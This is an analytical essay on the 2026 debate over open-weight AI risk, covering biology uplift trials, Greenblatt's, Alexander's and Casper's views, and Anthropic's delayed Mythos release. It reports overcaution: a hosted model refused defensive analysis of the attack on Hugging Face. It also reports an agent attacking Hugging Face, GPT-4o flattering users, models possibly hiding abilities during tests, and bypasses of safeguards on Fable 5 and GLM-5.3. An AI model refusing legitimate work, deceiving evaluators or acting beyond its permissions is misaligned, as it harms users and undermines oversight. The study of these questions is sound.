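Anthropic controls access to Claude, and in September 2026 it reported five cases of worrying biological research on the model. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, notes that the users were scientists and that Anthropic blocked them though no law required it. Kaelber (2026), in *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses*, adds that they hid which countries they were in while asking for help to enhance pathogens or toxins. This does not prove that they meant to make weapons, or that Claude gave them anything they could not have found elsewhere. Developers of open models cannot watch for such use, so their lack of similar reports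 is poor evidence that it does not happen.

Developers of open models have begun to run their own trials. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026), from the American company Reflection, describes a small trial of whether its model Beam gave novices more help in planning a biological attack than Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot. The difference was not statistically significant, and the participants did no laboratory work.

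Critics in 2023 wanted to know how much help a model gives beyond a search engine. Reflection, like OpenAI with gpt-oss, instead asked how much its model adds to a rival's. The trial would not show whether the two models were more helpful than the internet, even if both were much more helpful.

### Who changed their mind

Esvelt has revised his account of the past more than his expectations for the future. In May 2025 he presented *Large Language Models and Biological Misuse* (Esvelt, 2025) to a committee of the California State Assembly. He raised the objection that scientists had measured only a small benefit from AI, and answered, "In early 2024, that was (arguably) true!" He thought that models still made too many errors and that people were not yet skilled at using them. He expected substantial uplift within one to three years if progress continued at the same rate.

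This forecast was better than the one in the 2023 study because it had dates. It covers May 2026 to May 2028, so as of December 2026 it could still prove right or wrong. The laboratory trial cannot settle it because the trial used models from before that period.

He told the committee that open models "remain less capable for the moment". He saw no foreseeable solution to the security problems that sharing the weights of future models would create if those models could give world-leading scientific advice. He kept the central argument from 2023 but accepted that the open models of 2025 were not the most dangerous.

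His concern about closed models has become more prominent. According to the 2023 study, future models with good safeguards should remain safe if developers keep them on their own servers, monitor their use and correct their faults. In 2026 he showed The New York Times troubling answers he had obtained from ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, all closed models. Dance reports in *A.I. Bots Told Scientists How to Make Biological Weapons* that he wanted companies to withhold much more biological information and share it only with approved users. His emphasis has changed more than his beliefs, since he had also obtained dangerous instructions from ChatGPT in 2023. His results do suggest that keeping weights closed is not enough if the developer's safeguards are poor.

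Esvelt had also advised Anthropic and OpenAI, and Anjali Gopal, the 2023 study's first author, later worked for Anthropic. Both signed NTI's *Statement on Biosecurity Risks*, as did Bengio. Esvelt and Gopal's new connections give them some interest in the success of companies that sell closed models, but they issued their warning before the study's critics or later trials could influence them, and Esvelt has recently criticized those same companies.

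In 2024 RAND reported no significant effect, and in 2025 it published an argument that AI increases the risk. Different people wrote the two publications, about different generations of models, so the second was not a reversal of the first. Peppin and colleagues had little to retract either, because they had limited their reassurance to the models available at the time.

### How the same record supports both judgments

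People who call the 2023 alarm premature can point out that nobody showed Llama 2 helped an amateur more than a search engine did, and that stronger models produced no significant benefit in the trials of early 2024. A government that had banned Llama 2's release because of this study would have given up the benefits of an open model without good evidence that the ban made anyone safer.

People who say the warning was right can point out that models later became much better at biology and began to help experts with weapons-related planning, and that developers added safeguards because they could no longer rule out that models would give serious help to people with basic training. Gopal and colleagues had expected change in this direction, and it could have happened even if Llama 2 was harmless.

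However, they also wrote that releasing future models would spread capabilities "sufficient to acquire pandemic agents", and no published trial has shown a novice gaining such an ability from any model. Most of the evidence that models are giving more help comes from closed models. It applies to open models only if they reach the same level. They probably will if developers keep publishing stronger ones, but the delay gives governments and laboratories some time to improve their defences.

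The researchers also didn't specify a date or a level of capability in their forecast. If a new open model proved harmless, they could say that it was not yet capable enough. This makes the warning hard to refute and of limited use to a developer deciding whether to publish a particular model. Issuing the warning early was still reasonable, because nobody can recall published weights and because the liability law the researchers wanted would have taken years to pass.

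The trials measure how well people do once they have decided to try, so they also leave out part of the argument made by Gopal and colleagues, who thought that a helpful model would persuade more people to try: "Ease and apparent feasibility impact behavior." Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 people a year attempt an attack and each has a one in 1,000 chance of success, for an expected 0.1 successes a year. If AI makes each attempt 1.4 times as likely to succeed, the expected number rises to 0.14. If AI also doubles the number of attempts, the expected number rises to 0.28. No trial with volunteers can measure the effect on the number of attempts, and nobody has good data on it.

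A more useful test of the 2023 warning would repeat the laboratory trial using a current open model with its refusals removed, and would include people with some training in biology. Reflection wrote in November 2026 that it was in the early stages of laboratory trials for its more capable models.

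## Safety researchers who came to accept open weights or see benefits in them

Since 2025, several people who expect advanced AI to be extremely dangerous have argued against campaigning to stop open releases, or have started working to make released models safer. None of the three discussed here thinks open weights are safe. Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, would tolerate a large expected death toll from open models because he fears something worse. The blogger Scott Alexander has dropped one of his original reasons for opposing open AI. Stephen Casper, who studies AI safeguards at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, once thought the success of DeepSeek's open models would be temporary but now expects a steady supply of such models.

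### Greenblatt's estimate of the costs and benefits

Greenblatt posted *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* on 9 June 2025, soon after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with extra safeguards. He asked whether it would be bad to publish the weights of a model that could significantly help amateurs make biological weapons. He wanted his views on public record but did not mention having held different ones, so the essay does not show that he changed his mind.

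He first estimated how many deaths such open models would cause. COVID-19 killed around 30 million people, and he thought the models would raise the yearly chance of a similar pandemic by somewhat more than 0.1 percentage points. An increase of exactly 0.1 points would mean 30,000 expected deaths a year. He estimated about 100,000, which requires an increase of about 0.33 points or some pandemics much deadlier than COVID-19. He called the estimate quite uncertain because it depends on how many slightly competent bioterrorists there are and on whether a widely reported attack would inspire others. It also assumes that the models help amateurs, and the laboratory trial held that summer gives some reason to doubt that the models then available did.

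Greenblatt then valued the deaths at $1 million to $10 million per life, or $100 billion to $1 trillion a year. To offset that, publishing the weights would have to raise economic output by 0.1% to 1% compared with offering the same model on the developer's servers. He doubted that it would, and concluded that release would do more harm than good if nothing else were at stake.

But he put the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 30%, and expected AI to kill perhaps 20% of humanity on average, counting takeover and other causes. He thought open weights could lower these risks by letting researchers outside the AI companies fine-tune the models freely and study their inner workings, and by showing the public sooner what AI can do. Public awareness might also make it harder for a small group to seize power with AI's help.

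Greenblatt did not calculate the size of these benefits, but by his numbers even tiny ones could outweigh the deaths. Twenty percent of 8 billion people is 1.6 billion expected deaths. 100,000 is one part in 16,000 of that, so a year of open release would prevent more deaths than it caused if it reduced the larger danger by more than that fraction. For someone who expected AI to kill only 0.2% of humanity, the reduction would have to exceed one part in 160.

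His fear of AI takeover therefore makes him more tolerant of open weights, though many people would expect the opposite. His conclusion is fragile because it depends on a very small change in risk. He admits that open models might help outsiders build more powerful AI, and if that raised the risk by one part in 16,000, it would double the harm instead of cancelling it. Nobody can measure effects that small, so whether open weights reduce takeover risk at all is a matter of judgment.

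Greenblatt did not recommend releasing such models. He wrote that doing so would mean "a large tax in blood" for an uncertain benefit, and that a company would be acting aggressively if it released them without an impartial body's approval. But he advised people mainly worried about AI takeover not to campaign against release, partly because open models are popular and the fight would be costly. He suggested they instead press companies to keep their existing safety promises, test their models properly, leave virology out of the training data and support better screening of DNA orders.

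He thought open release would probably become harmful once models could do any of the following:

- speed up AI research substantially, perhaps making algorithms improve 1.5 times as fast
- copy themselves and keep running without human help
- significantly speed up the development of new biological weapons, though he was less certain about this one

He would also object to a release that revealed important technical advances to rival developers. He would see much less reason to accept the deaths if companies gave safety researchers better access to closed models, or if he came to trust governments and companies to handle later risks well.

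Some opponents of open weights want to resist early releases to set a precedent for more dangerous ones. Greenblatt was not persuaded, because he thought this meant a big fight over a weak demand for a small gain. In 2019, Buck Shlegeris had convinced Connor Leahy of nearly the opposite, that researchers needed norms of caution before anyone built something truly dangerous. Greenblatt also guessed that large companies and governments would not want to publish models above his limits, which would make a precedent less necessary. If he is wrong, his advice leaves little opposition in place when it is needed.

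### Whether safety researchers use the largest models

A commenter challenged the research benefit, writing that safety researchers had barely used DeepSeek's large R1 and V3 models and mostly worked with models of 8 billion or 32 billion parameters. The commenter added that developers could remove biology from a small model's training data at little commercial cost, since customers who want broad knowledge prefer large models. If so, releasing only small models could preserve most of the research without making the most dangerous weights public.

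Greenblatt answered that people did use a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, that models of this size could come fairly close to the best, and that larger ones would become more useful as software for studying them improved. He also conceded a substantial chance that further open models would basically not matter for safety research. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, cite two safety projects that R1 made possible. This supports him a little by showing that large open models have some research value, but it hardly establishes a benefit worth 100,000 lives a year, so more of the justification has to come from the argument about public awareness.

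Another commenter feared that a dangerous model might hide its abilities during testing and that the developer would then publish it in good faith. Greenblatt's limits would offer no protection in that case, because they depend on someone noticing that a model has crossed them. The commenter also thought some people should call open release a terrible idea in advance, so that others would listen to them after a disaster.

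Open models had improved a great deal by November 2026, but some people who feared AI takeover still did not see them as an urgent danger. In *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem*, danielms (2026) argued that open models still could not work well enough or long enough to improve themselves, and that small laboratories lacked the computing power to use them for that purpose. He wanted governments to stop development at the leading companies first. He disclosed that he works for a company that serves open models. His argument is about which danger comes first, so it does not show that the risk from hackers or bioterrorists is low.

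### What Scott Alexander revised

Alexander gives the clearest account of changing his mind. He had objected to OpenAI's original plan to be open, and his essay on the subject prompted Sutskever's email to Musk in January 2016. In an August 2026 post on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, he explains that he and others had not understood how much AI would depend on computing power. They pictured it as an algorithm that could leak, allowing anyone who had it to "be their own frontier lab". In fact, he writes, people who download a model can use it but not improve on it.

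He changed his view of the danger, and he had good evidence for doing so. Ten years of increasingly expensive training runs have shown everyone, whatever their interests, that having a model's weights doesn't enable a person to build its successor. He goes slightly too far, because people can improve an open model at particular tasks by fine-tuning it, as DeepSeek did with Llama. But they can't turn it into the world's best model without the leading companies' computing power.

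He now calls himself neutral on open weights. He doubts that open release can last, but sees no need to spend political effort on ending it, because he thinks governments will act after the first small disaster. He argues that advocates should demand action in advance only when waiting for a disaster would be too late. He puts AI takeover in this category because a superintelligent system would hide its intentions until it could win. With hacking, he expects that people would suffer billions of dollars in damage and then ban the models.

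Bioterrorism worries him more. He notes that the median death toll of the non-state bioterrorist attacks listed on Wikipedia is zero. He argues that AI will make such attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective, and he expects a government to panic as soon as somebody uses AI to kill two people with anthrax. He acknowledges the main objection, which is that attempts are so rare and AI improves so quickly that nobody may try an attack while AI makes it only slightly more effective.

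The first disaster also might not be small, since most of the 100,000 deaths in Greenblatt's estimate come from a small chance of a pandemic that kills millions. A ban would leave the model that the attackers used in circulation and could only prevent the release of stronger ones. That is enough if danger rises gradually, but too late if one model makes a large difference. Alexander's patience also depends on a fairly confident forecast of how governments will behave. Jack Clark had come to doubt proposed limits on open models in 2024 because he distrusted confident forecasts.

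### Casper and the argument from inevitability

In a late 2025 talk, *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models: Wonderful, Terrible & Inevitable*, Casper told fellow safety researchers that such models spread power and make a great deal of safety research possible, benefits he found hard to overstate. To show why the models are also terrible, he cited about 7,000 on Hugging Face that people had altered to remove their safeguards, and reports that offenders prefer open image generators for making sexual images of children because nobody can monitor their use.

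He based his argument for inevitability mostly on what had happened. When DeepSeek became famous in January 2025, he expected a "flash in the pan", but a new and very capable open model then appeared every few weeks. He raised his forecast of how many such models there would be, which made him more worried about them. He therefore thinks safety researchers should work on managing the risks of open models, whether or not they approve of any particular release.

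People can accept that conclusion without favouring open release. Bengio, who would keep the most dangerous models closed, is one of Casper's 21 co-authors on the 2026 paper. Another is a researcher from Hugging Face, which distributes open models.

The inevitability of open weights is a much weaker reason for a developer to publish. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, observes that most of the capable open models are Chinese, and names GLM-5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8. A supply that depends on a handful of companies in one country could shrink if their government changed its policy. Open models also lag behind closed ones. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an Epoch AI analysis, finds that the best open model for hacking tasks performs as well as the best closed ones did six or seven months earlier.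 A leading developer that published its strongest model would therefore give attackers its capabilities about half a year sooner. The inevitability argument works better for a model that is no stronger than the open ones already available.

Hedlin starts from the same facts but wants the United States to make safer open models a national priority, so that China does not supply the whole world. A well-protected American model would be useful to the many businesses that just want a reliable model, but a criminal could still choose the least protected one available.

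### Making a released model safer

Casper and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, then restored the previous version after outsiders found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than 3 million times a month.

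They describe 16 unsolved technical problems in five groups, which follow a model from its training data to its use by strangers.

| Stage | What developers could do | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Leave out dangerous material so that the model never learns it | Attack and defence often require the same knowledge, especially in hacking |
| Training | Make the model resist harmful fine-tuning | Enough further training can undo any safeguard |
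| Testing | Try to make the model dangerous before release, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss | Few developers do this, and researchers have not settled on the best tests |
| Staged deployment | Publish part of the model and run the rest on the developer's servers | The arrangement must be secure, fast and attractive to users |
| Tracing | Mark copies and work out which model came from which | Many people alter and republish models in different countries |

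Filtering the training data has produced the best results. Casper reported that a team he was on had removed hazardous biology from the data before training, which made a model about ten times as resistant to harmful biological fine-tuning as earlier methods could. The filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training, though it also removed many harmless documents. But filtering had made little difference to gpt-oss. Casper and colleagues infer that the details of the filtering matter a great deal, and that it works better on whole scientific fields than on habits such as refusing harmful requests.

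Protections added after the main training have done badly. According to Casper, the best of them withstand a few dozen steps of hostile fine-tuning, or a couple of hundred at most, which would barely slow the well-funded attacker OpenAI imagined for gpt-oss. *Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, an essay on biological risk, explains that the problem is hard because an attacker can remove any filter placed around an open model. Any protection therefore has to be inside the weights, where further training can wear it away.

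Casper is nonetheless optimistic about progress, and his agenda is worth pursuing even if it only makes attacks harder. But nobody can yet reliably do what it proposes, so for now it is a better argument for research into safer release than for releasing a dangerous model.

Some developers have adopted parts of this approach. Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) says that a developer should consider whether a model is safe and whether the world is ready for it, then choose "the most open option the evidence supports". The company, which had just published two open models, wants to build up defences through staged releases. In 2025, Özcan and colleagues had likewise rejected a simple choice between open and closed. Such plans help only if a developer is sometimes willing to stop before the last step.

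### The attack on Hugging Face

In the summer of 2026, a security incident gave advocates of open models an example to cite. OpenAI researchers testing one of their systems accidentally let its agent attack Hugging Face's computers. The agent took tens of thousands of actions and accessed some datasets and login credentials. Hugging Face tried to analyse its records of the attack with a commercial hosted model, which refused on safety grounds. Hugging Face then used GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own machines.

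Andrew Ng, the founder of the education company DeepLearning.AI, described the incident in a letter to readers, *When Guardrails Go Wrong* (2026), as a clear example of how open models make cyber defence easier. Ng already supported open models and thought much of the talk about their danger was an attempt to win favourable regulation, so he was offering new evidence for his view, not revising it.

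There is good evidence that Hugging Face could study the attack without sending passwords and private records to another company only by using a model it could run itself. The refusal matters less to the case for open weights, because the owner of a closed model can correct an overcautious filter or give known defenders a version without it. Ng wrote that "other closed models" had failed, but his account mentions only one. Since GLM-5.2 would have answered an attacker's questions just as readily, the incident can't show whether open weights help attackers or defenders more.

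Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, thinks systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a safety nonprofit, calls this overstated. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, he argues that a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week, which a hospital can't do. Hugging Face is a technology company with many AI specialists, so it is a poor example of how a hospital would cope.

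### What the tests of GLM-5.2 found

SaferAI had tested the same model, GLM-5.2. According to The Next Web, SaferAI found that it trailed two leading closed models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, by a few months in hacking and biology. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or potentially dangerous biology tasks, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test on it. Papadatos concluded that developers should not publish dangerous capabilities at all.

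The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had more mixed findings. CAISI (2026) rated GLM-5.2's hacking ability as similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier. The model helped develop attacks and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models did, which implies that it blocked some. It also seemed harder to trick than other Chinese open models. But CAISI added that anyone running the model on their own machines could get around its safeguards, however robust they were.

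For that reason, GLM-5.2's failure to refuse matters mainly for casual users, and its capabilities are a better guide to how much it helps a determined attacker. *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by the security company Irregular, is fairly reassuring about those capabilities. Irregular found that the model often completed the early stages of a long attack but never finished one, and that it was less reliable than closed models of similar ability. Z.ai's release in June probably gave attackers a useful assistant, but not one that could replace a skilled hacker.

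On 14 August Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks of safety work because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, as Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported. Vetted security partners tested the model in the meantime. The delay was a change in practice for Z.ai, which had published no safety framework for GLM-5.2, but the company may have acted because the new model was stronger and not because its views had changed. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary restriction with the practice of OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using their most capable models for hacking.

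Two weeks earlier, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had written in *Our position on open-weights models* (2026) that his position had not changed. He denied that Anthropic had ever sought a ban on open models and called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". His main fear was that authoritarian governments would build the most powerful AI, and he thought that whether they published the weights made no difference to that danger. Alexander found the statement ambiguous because Amodei had praised only harmless open models, while the industry expected open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year.

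Anthropic soon judged that such a model had arrived. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, published on 29 September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported that GLM-5.3 could build complete attacks by itself, and that simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The same techniques failed against Claude models with safeguards. Anthropic sells those models, so it had a commercial reason to publish the comparison, but its researchers also acknowledged that GLM-5.3 could help defenders. Z.ai had delayed releasing the weights for two weeks of testing, but the model's safeguards still could not withstand simple techniques.

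## Anthropic's delay of Claude Mythos and how it was judged within the year

In April 2026, Anthropic declined to release Claude Mythos Preview to the public and instead gave it to selected organisations, so that they could repair their software before attackers had a similar model. In June, it released a public version with filters meant to block cybersecurity work. The AI critic Gary Marcus took that release as proof of a publicity routine dating back to GPT-2. When Anthropic warned about GLM-5.3 in September, it compared that model with Mythos Preview. In October, Dario Amodei defended the delay and said Anthropic had probably lost much of its lead because of it.

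Outside tests support Anthropic's claim that Mythos Preview was unusually good at attacking software. It is less clear how much the delay achieved. When a comparable open model arrived at the end of August, maintainers of open-source software had fixed only a small fraction of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them.

### From February to November 2026

Constantin (2026) reports in *I take responsibility* that Amodei says Anthropic first had Mythos-class models in February. The company announced Mythos Preview on 7 April together with a partner programme, described in Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Eleven outside organisations joined at the start, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 others that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in free use of the model and donated $4 million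 to open-source security groups.

Anthropic wrote in its announcement that it did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available, but that it eventually wanted all its users to have models of this class. It first needed safeguards that could block these models' most dangerous output, and it intended to test the safeguards on a weaker model.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| February | Anthropic has its first models of the Mythos class |
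| 7 April | It announces Mythos Preview, for partners only |
| 28 May | It says wide release of such models is weeks away |
| 2 June | It extends the partner programme to about 150 more organisations |
| 9 June | It releases Fable 5 to everyone and Mythos 5 to selected partners |
| 12 June | The US government applies export controls, and Anthropic suspends both models |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |
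| 14 August | Z.ai announces GLM-5.3 and holds back the weights for two weeks |
| 6 October | Anthropic opens three levels of access for security professionals |
| 30 November | Anthropic announces a pause in general releases of new frontier models |

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 has classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check each conversation and block requests that look harmful. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards.

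The public had Fable 5 for only three days before the export controls interrupted access. The US government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had got around Fable 5's safeguards and used it to identify several software flaws. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. The order barred foreign nationals from both models. Anthropic could not reliably check which users were foreign nationals, so it cut off everyone, which it could do at once because it had not released the weights.

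Anthropic then tested other models on the same tasks. It reported that several weaker ones, including the open model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws, and that every model it tried could match the one demonstration. If so, the bypass added almost no risk, although Anthropic was defending its own product. It trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocked harmless programming requests more often. The government lifted the controls on 30 June.

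### The evidence published in April

An exploit is code that takes advantage of a flaw in a program, for instance to seize control of the machine running it. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's models on flaws in the Firefox browser. Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits, while the previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, had produced two in several hundred attempts. Firefox's developers had already fixed these flaws, so the test measured the ability to exploit known flaws and gave little evidence of the ability to find new ones.

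In another test, the researchers ran the models on about a thousand open-source projects and graded the worst failure each model could cause on a scale from 1 to 5. Opus 4.6 reached level 3 once. Mythos Preview reached level 5, complete control of the program, on ten fully patched projects.

Mythos Preview also found previously unknown flaws, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Human specialists reviewed 198 of the model's reports and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of cases. Anthropic's announcement featured a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, but Carlini and colleagues thought an attacker would struggle to exploit it.

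They also reported that Anthropic engineers with no security training had asked the model for an exploit overnight and had a complete one by morning. This is relevant to uplift because it suggests the model could replace rare expertise. But it is an anecdote about the company's own staff, and nobody compared them with similar people using an older model.

Maintainers had fixed less than 1% of the flaws, so Anthropic could not safely publish the details. For some flaws it instead published cryptographic hashes, which are short codes computed from a document. Outsiders can later use a hash to confirm that the document existed when the hash was published and has not changed since.

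This evidence was much stronger than the list of imagined misuses OpenAI had offered for withholding GPT-2, a contrast The Decoder also drew in April. Anthropic also had an easier case to prove, because a tester can confirm that a program has crashed, whereas a persuasive fake article does harm only if enough people believe it and act on it. Neither company could show how much damage criminals would do.

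### What independent tests found

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, had early access to Mythos Preview. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks and describes the model as a step up in a field that was already improving rapidly.

In June the research group Epoch AI combined about fifteen cybersecurity tests into one index. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) puts Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (with a 90% range of 3 to 13 months) and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 two to three months ahead. Some people had thought the two models were equal, partly because they relied on results from an early version of Mythos Preview and partly because both models scored close to the maximum on several tests.

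These tests mostly measured the ability to exploit flaws. Epoch AI was less sure that Mythos Preview was much better than older models at discovering them. Serious flaws recorded at 21 notable organisations were 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had just given partners a lot of free computing, and an older model might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget.

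The results from curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, support that doubt. Its maintainers had already used several AI tools to check the code. Mythos Preview then found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than the earlier tools. But one program that others had already searched thoroughly is a hard test, and the results are weak evidence of how the model would perform on neglected software.

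### The first reactions

On the day of the announcement, Willison (2026) wrote in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* that calling a model too dangerous is a great way to create buzz, but added, "in this case I expect their caution is warranted."

He checked part of the story himself and found a repair in OpenBSD's public records, dated 25 March, to code that was indeed about 27 years old. He also quoted people who maintain important software, including Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior Linux developer, who said that AI-written security reports had recently changed from obvious rubbish to real findings. Since few people had Mythos Preview, most of those reports presumably came from other models. The reports were good evidence that AI had become dangerous to badly maintained software, but weaker evidence that Mythos Preview needed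 special treatment.

Other experts thought Anthropic was exaggerating. Yann LeCun, formerly of Meta, dismissed the reaction as "drama" and argued that smaller or cheaper models could achieve similar results, according to Stephenson Harwood's *That Mythos moment*. The security expert Bruce Schneier called the partner programme "a fantastic PR move". In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), he also said it was simply untrue that Mythos found flaws better than other models. His claim is stronger than the evidence supports, since Epoch AI could not settle the question. It also leaves out the exploitation of flaws, where Mythos Preview's advantage was clearest.

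AISLE, a security start-up, reported that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* points out that such findings weaken the argument for restricting Mythos in particular, because withholding one model does little if attackers can use others. The situation is no less dangerous, however, because defenders have even less time if cheap models can find serious flaws.

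Boaz Barak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, objected on different grounds, which did not depend on Mythos being harmless. He urged Anthropic to release the model immediately, if necessary in a version that refused too many security requests, because a developer learns much more about a model once the public uses it.

### Whether the June release disproved the warning

Two months after the announcement, Marcus noted in *The revenge of Claude Mythos* that the world had not ended and that Anthropic was now selling the model it had called too dangerous. He added that Amodei, his sister Daniela and Clark had all put their names to OpenAI's GPT-2 announcement in 2019. In his view, they had followed the same routine of "Scare, hype, release" for seven years.

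The model Anthropic put on sale, Fable 5, differed from the one it had withheld. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that Fable 5 would not carry out cybersecurity tasks and that a different model, Opus 4.8, would answer such requests. The less restricted version remained available only to vetted users. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes a later version as also restricted, with access only for approved security defenders and life scientists.

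Anthropic had also said in April that it wanted to release models of this class once it had suitable safeguards. The June release carried out that plan, so it doesn't show that the company had stopped believing its warning. The two quiet months don't show that the delay was needless, because they would also have followed a successful delay.

Marcus is more convincing about motives. He wrote that Anthropic's valuation rose sharply after the warning, and a company that profits from seeming to have dangerously powerful technology has a reason to describe its technology that way. His case would be stronger if outside tests had found the model ordinary.

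Anthropic should also have explained the speed of the release more fully. In April it wrote that defending the world's software might take years. Seven weeks later it was preparing a wide release, citing "swift progress" on safeguards, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans Wide Release of Mythos-Level AI Models in Weeks* (2026). The two statements are compatible only if the timing of the public release depended on filters rather than on repairs to software.

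That makes Barak's objection harder to answer. If filters made the model safe enough in June, cruder filters might have been enough in April. Wiblin, in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, accepts that broad access with "trigger-happy guardrails" would probably have been fine. People could then have used the model for medicine or ordinary programming months earlier.

Anthropic can reply in part that a version rushed out in April would probably have had worse filters. It doubled the staff working on these safeguards in the month before the launch, and Amazon's researchers still got past them within days, if only in a minor way. But Anthropic could have compensated for worse filters by blocking nearly everything to do with security, and it published no test showing that this would have failed. The strongest criticism of the delay is therefore that a less drastic precaution may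 have been available, which could be true even if every claim about the model's abilities was correct.

### How much defenders repaired

In its May update on *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic said that it and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and that progress now depended on how fast people could verify, report and fix them. The figures for open-source software show that this work was slow.

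| Date in 2026 | Flaws reported to open-source projects | Known to be fixed | Share fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May | 1,596 | 97 | 6% |
| 2 November | 5,087 | 629 | 12% |

The first row comes from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, and the second from Anthropic's public record (2026). Fewer than 100 confirmed repairs is a small result for the weeks before Fable 5's release. Schneier complained in June that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic was asking people to trust data it would not release. Anthropic's public record now gives details of flaws once the deadline for repairing them has passed, which partly answers his second complaint.

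Five months into the programme, the security company VulnCheck calculated a much lower repair rate of 0.8%, or 202 repairs among 26,153 findings. This probably makes the programme look worse than it was. Anthropic has people check its findings before it reports them, and it had reported only about a tenth, so some of the rest may turn out to be minor or mistaken. Still, a flaw that Anthropic has found but not yet reported remains dangerous, because an attacker with a similar model could find it too.

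Large organisations that could repair their own products did better. Wiblin says Firefox's security fixes rose from 25 in January to 423 in April, and attributes more than 200 of April's to Mythos and the software built around it. That is more than twice the total the Cloud Security Alliance counted across 281 open-source projects. Firefox has paid staff, whereas many open-source projects rely on volunteers. Daniel Stenberg, who leads curl, told Willison's readers that he was spending hours a day on the flood of reports, even though many were very good.

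The partner programme therefore protected some widely used products, and probably their users, before attackers had a comparable tool. It did much less for the many smaller programs that other software depends on. More money for repairs might have helped those programs more than another month of delay. Anthropic gave only $4 million in donations, compared with $100 million in credits for a model that finds flaws.

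### GLM-5.3 and the time gained

Anthropic's second reason for acting quickly in April was that it expected other developers to have similar models soon, though it gave no date. By 23 June, a version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 for security work was beating Mythos 5 on key tests, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026).

OpenAI's model did not end the head start, because OpenAI also limits access to its strongest security models. GLM-5.3 came closer, because Z.ai published its weights around the end of August under a licence that lets almost anyone use them.

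How near it came depends on the test:

- **Reproducing known flaws.** GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on a test called CyberGym, as Axios reported, slightly above Mythos Preview's 83.1%. Epoch AI considers that test almost exhausted, so the scores say little about which model is stronger.
- **Building exploits.** Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, reports that it succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. That is about 12% against 14%.

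The second result is more informative because Mythos Preview had stood out for its skill at exploitation. Fasano and colleagues wrote that comparable models "have now arrived". The exploit figures support this claim, though it also suited Anthropic by making the April warning look prescient.

GLM-5.3's weights came out a little under five months after the April announcement. That gap is the best available estimate of how much time defenders gained. The June release of Fable 5 did not shorten that time, because Fable 5 blocked the relevant work. The estimate also fits the usual lag between closed and open models. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* finds that two earlier open models performed like closed ones released four to seven months before them.

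But it is an upper limit on what the delay achieved. Anthropic could have sold an unrestricted Mythos through an API and still watched for attacks and closed accounts, so criminals would have had worse access to it than they later had to GLM-5.3. And if Barak was right that a heavily filtered version would have been safe in April, defenders could have had the same five months without making the public wait.

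GLM-5.3 also gives a rough idea of what might have happened if Anthropic had not delayed Mythos, since it has similar ability and anyone can use it. Blanco reports that by 6 October, more than a month after Z.ai published the weights, Nathan Lambert knew of no serious attack publicly attributed to it. Lambert thought this weakened the case for banning open models. The lack of known attacks is also slight evidence against Anthropic's April warning that the consequences for economies and national security "could be severe".

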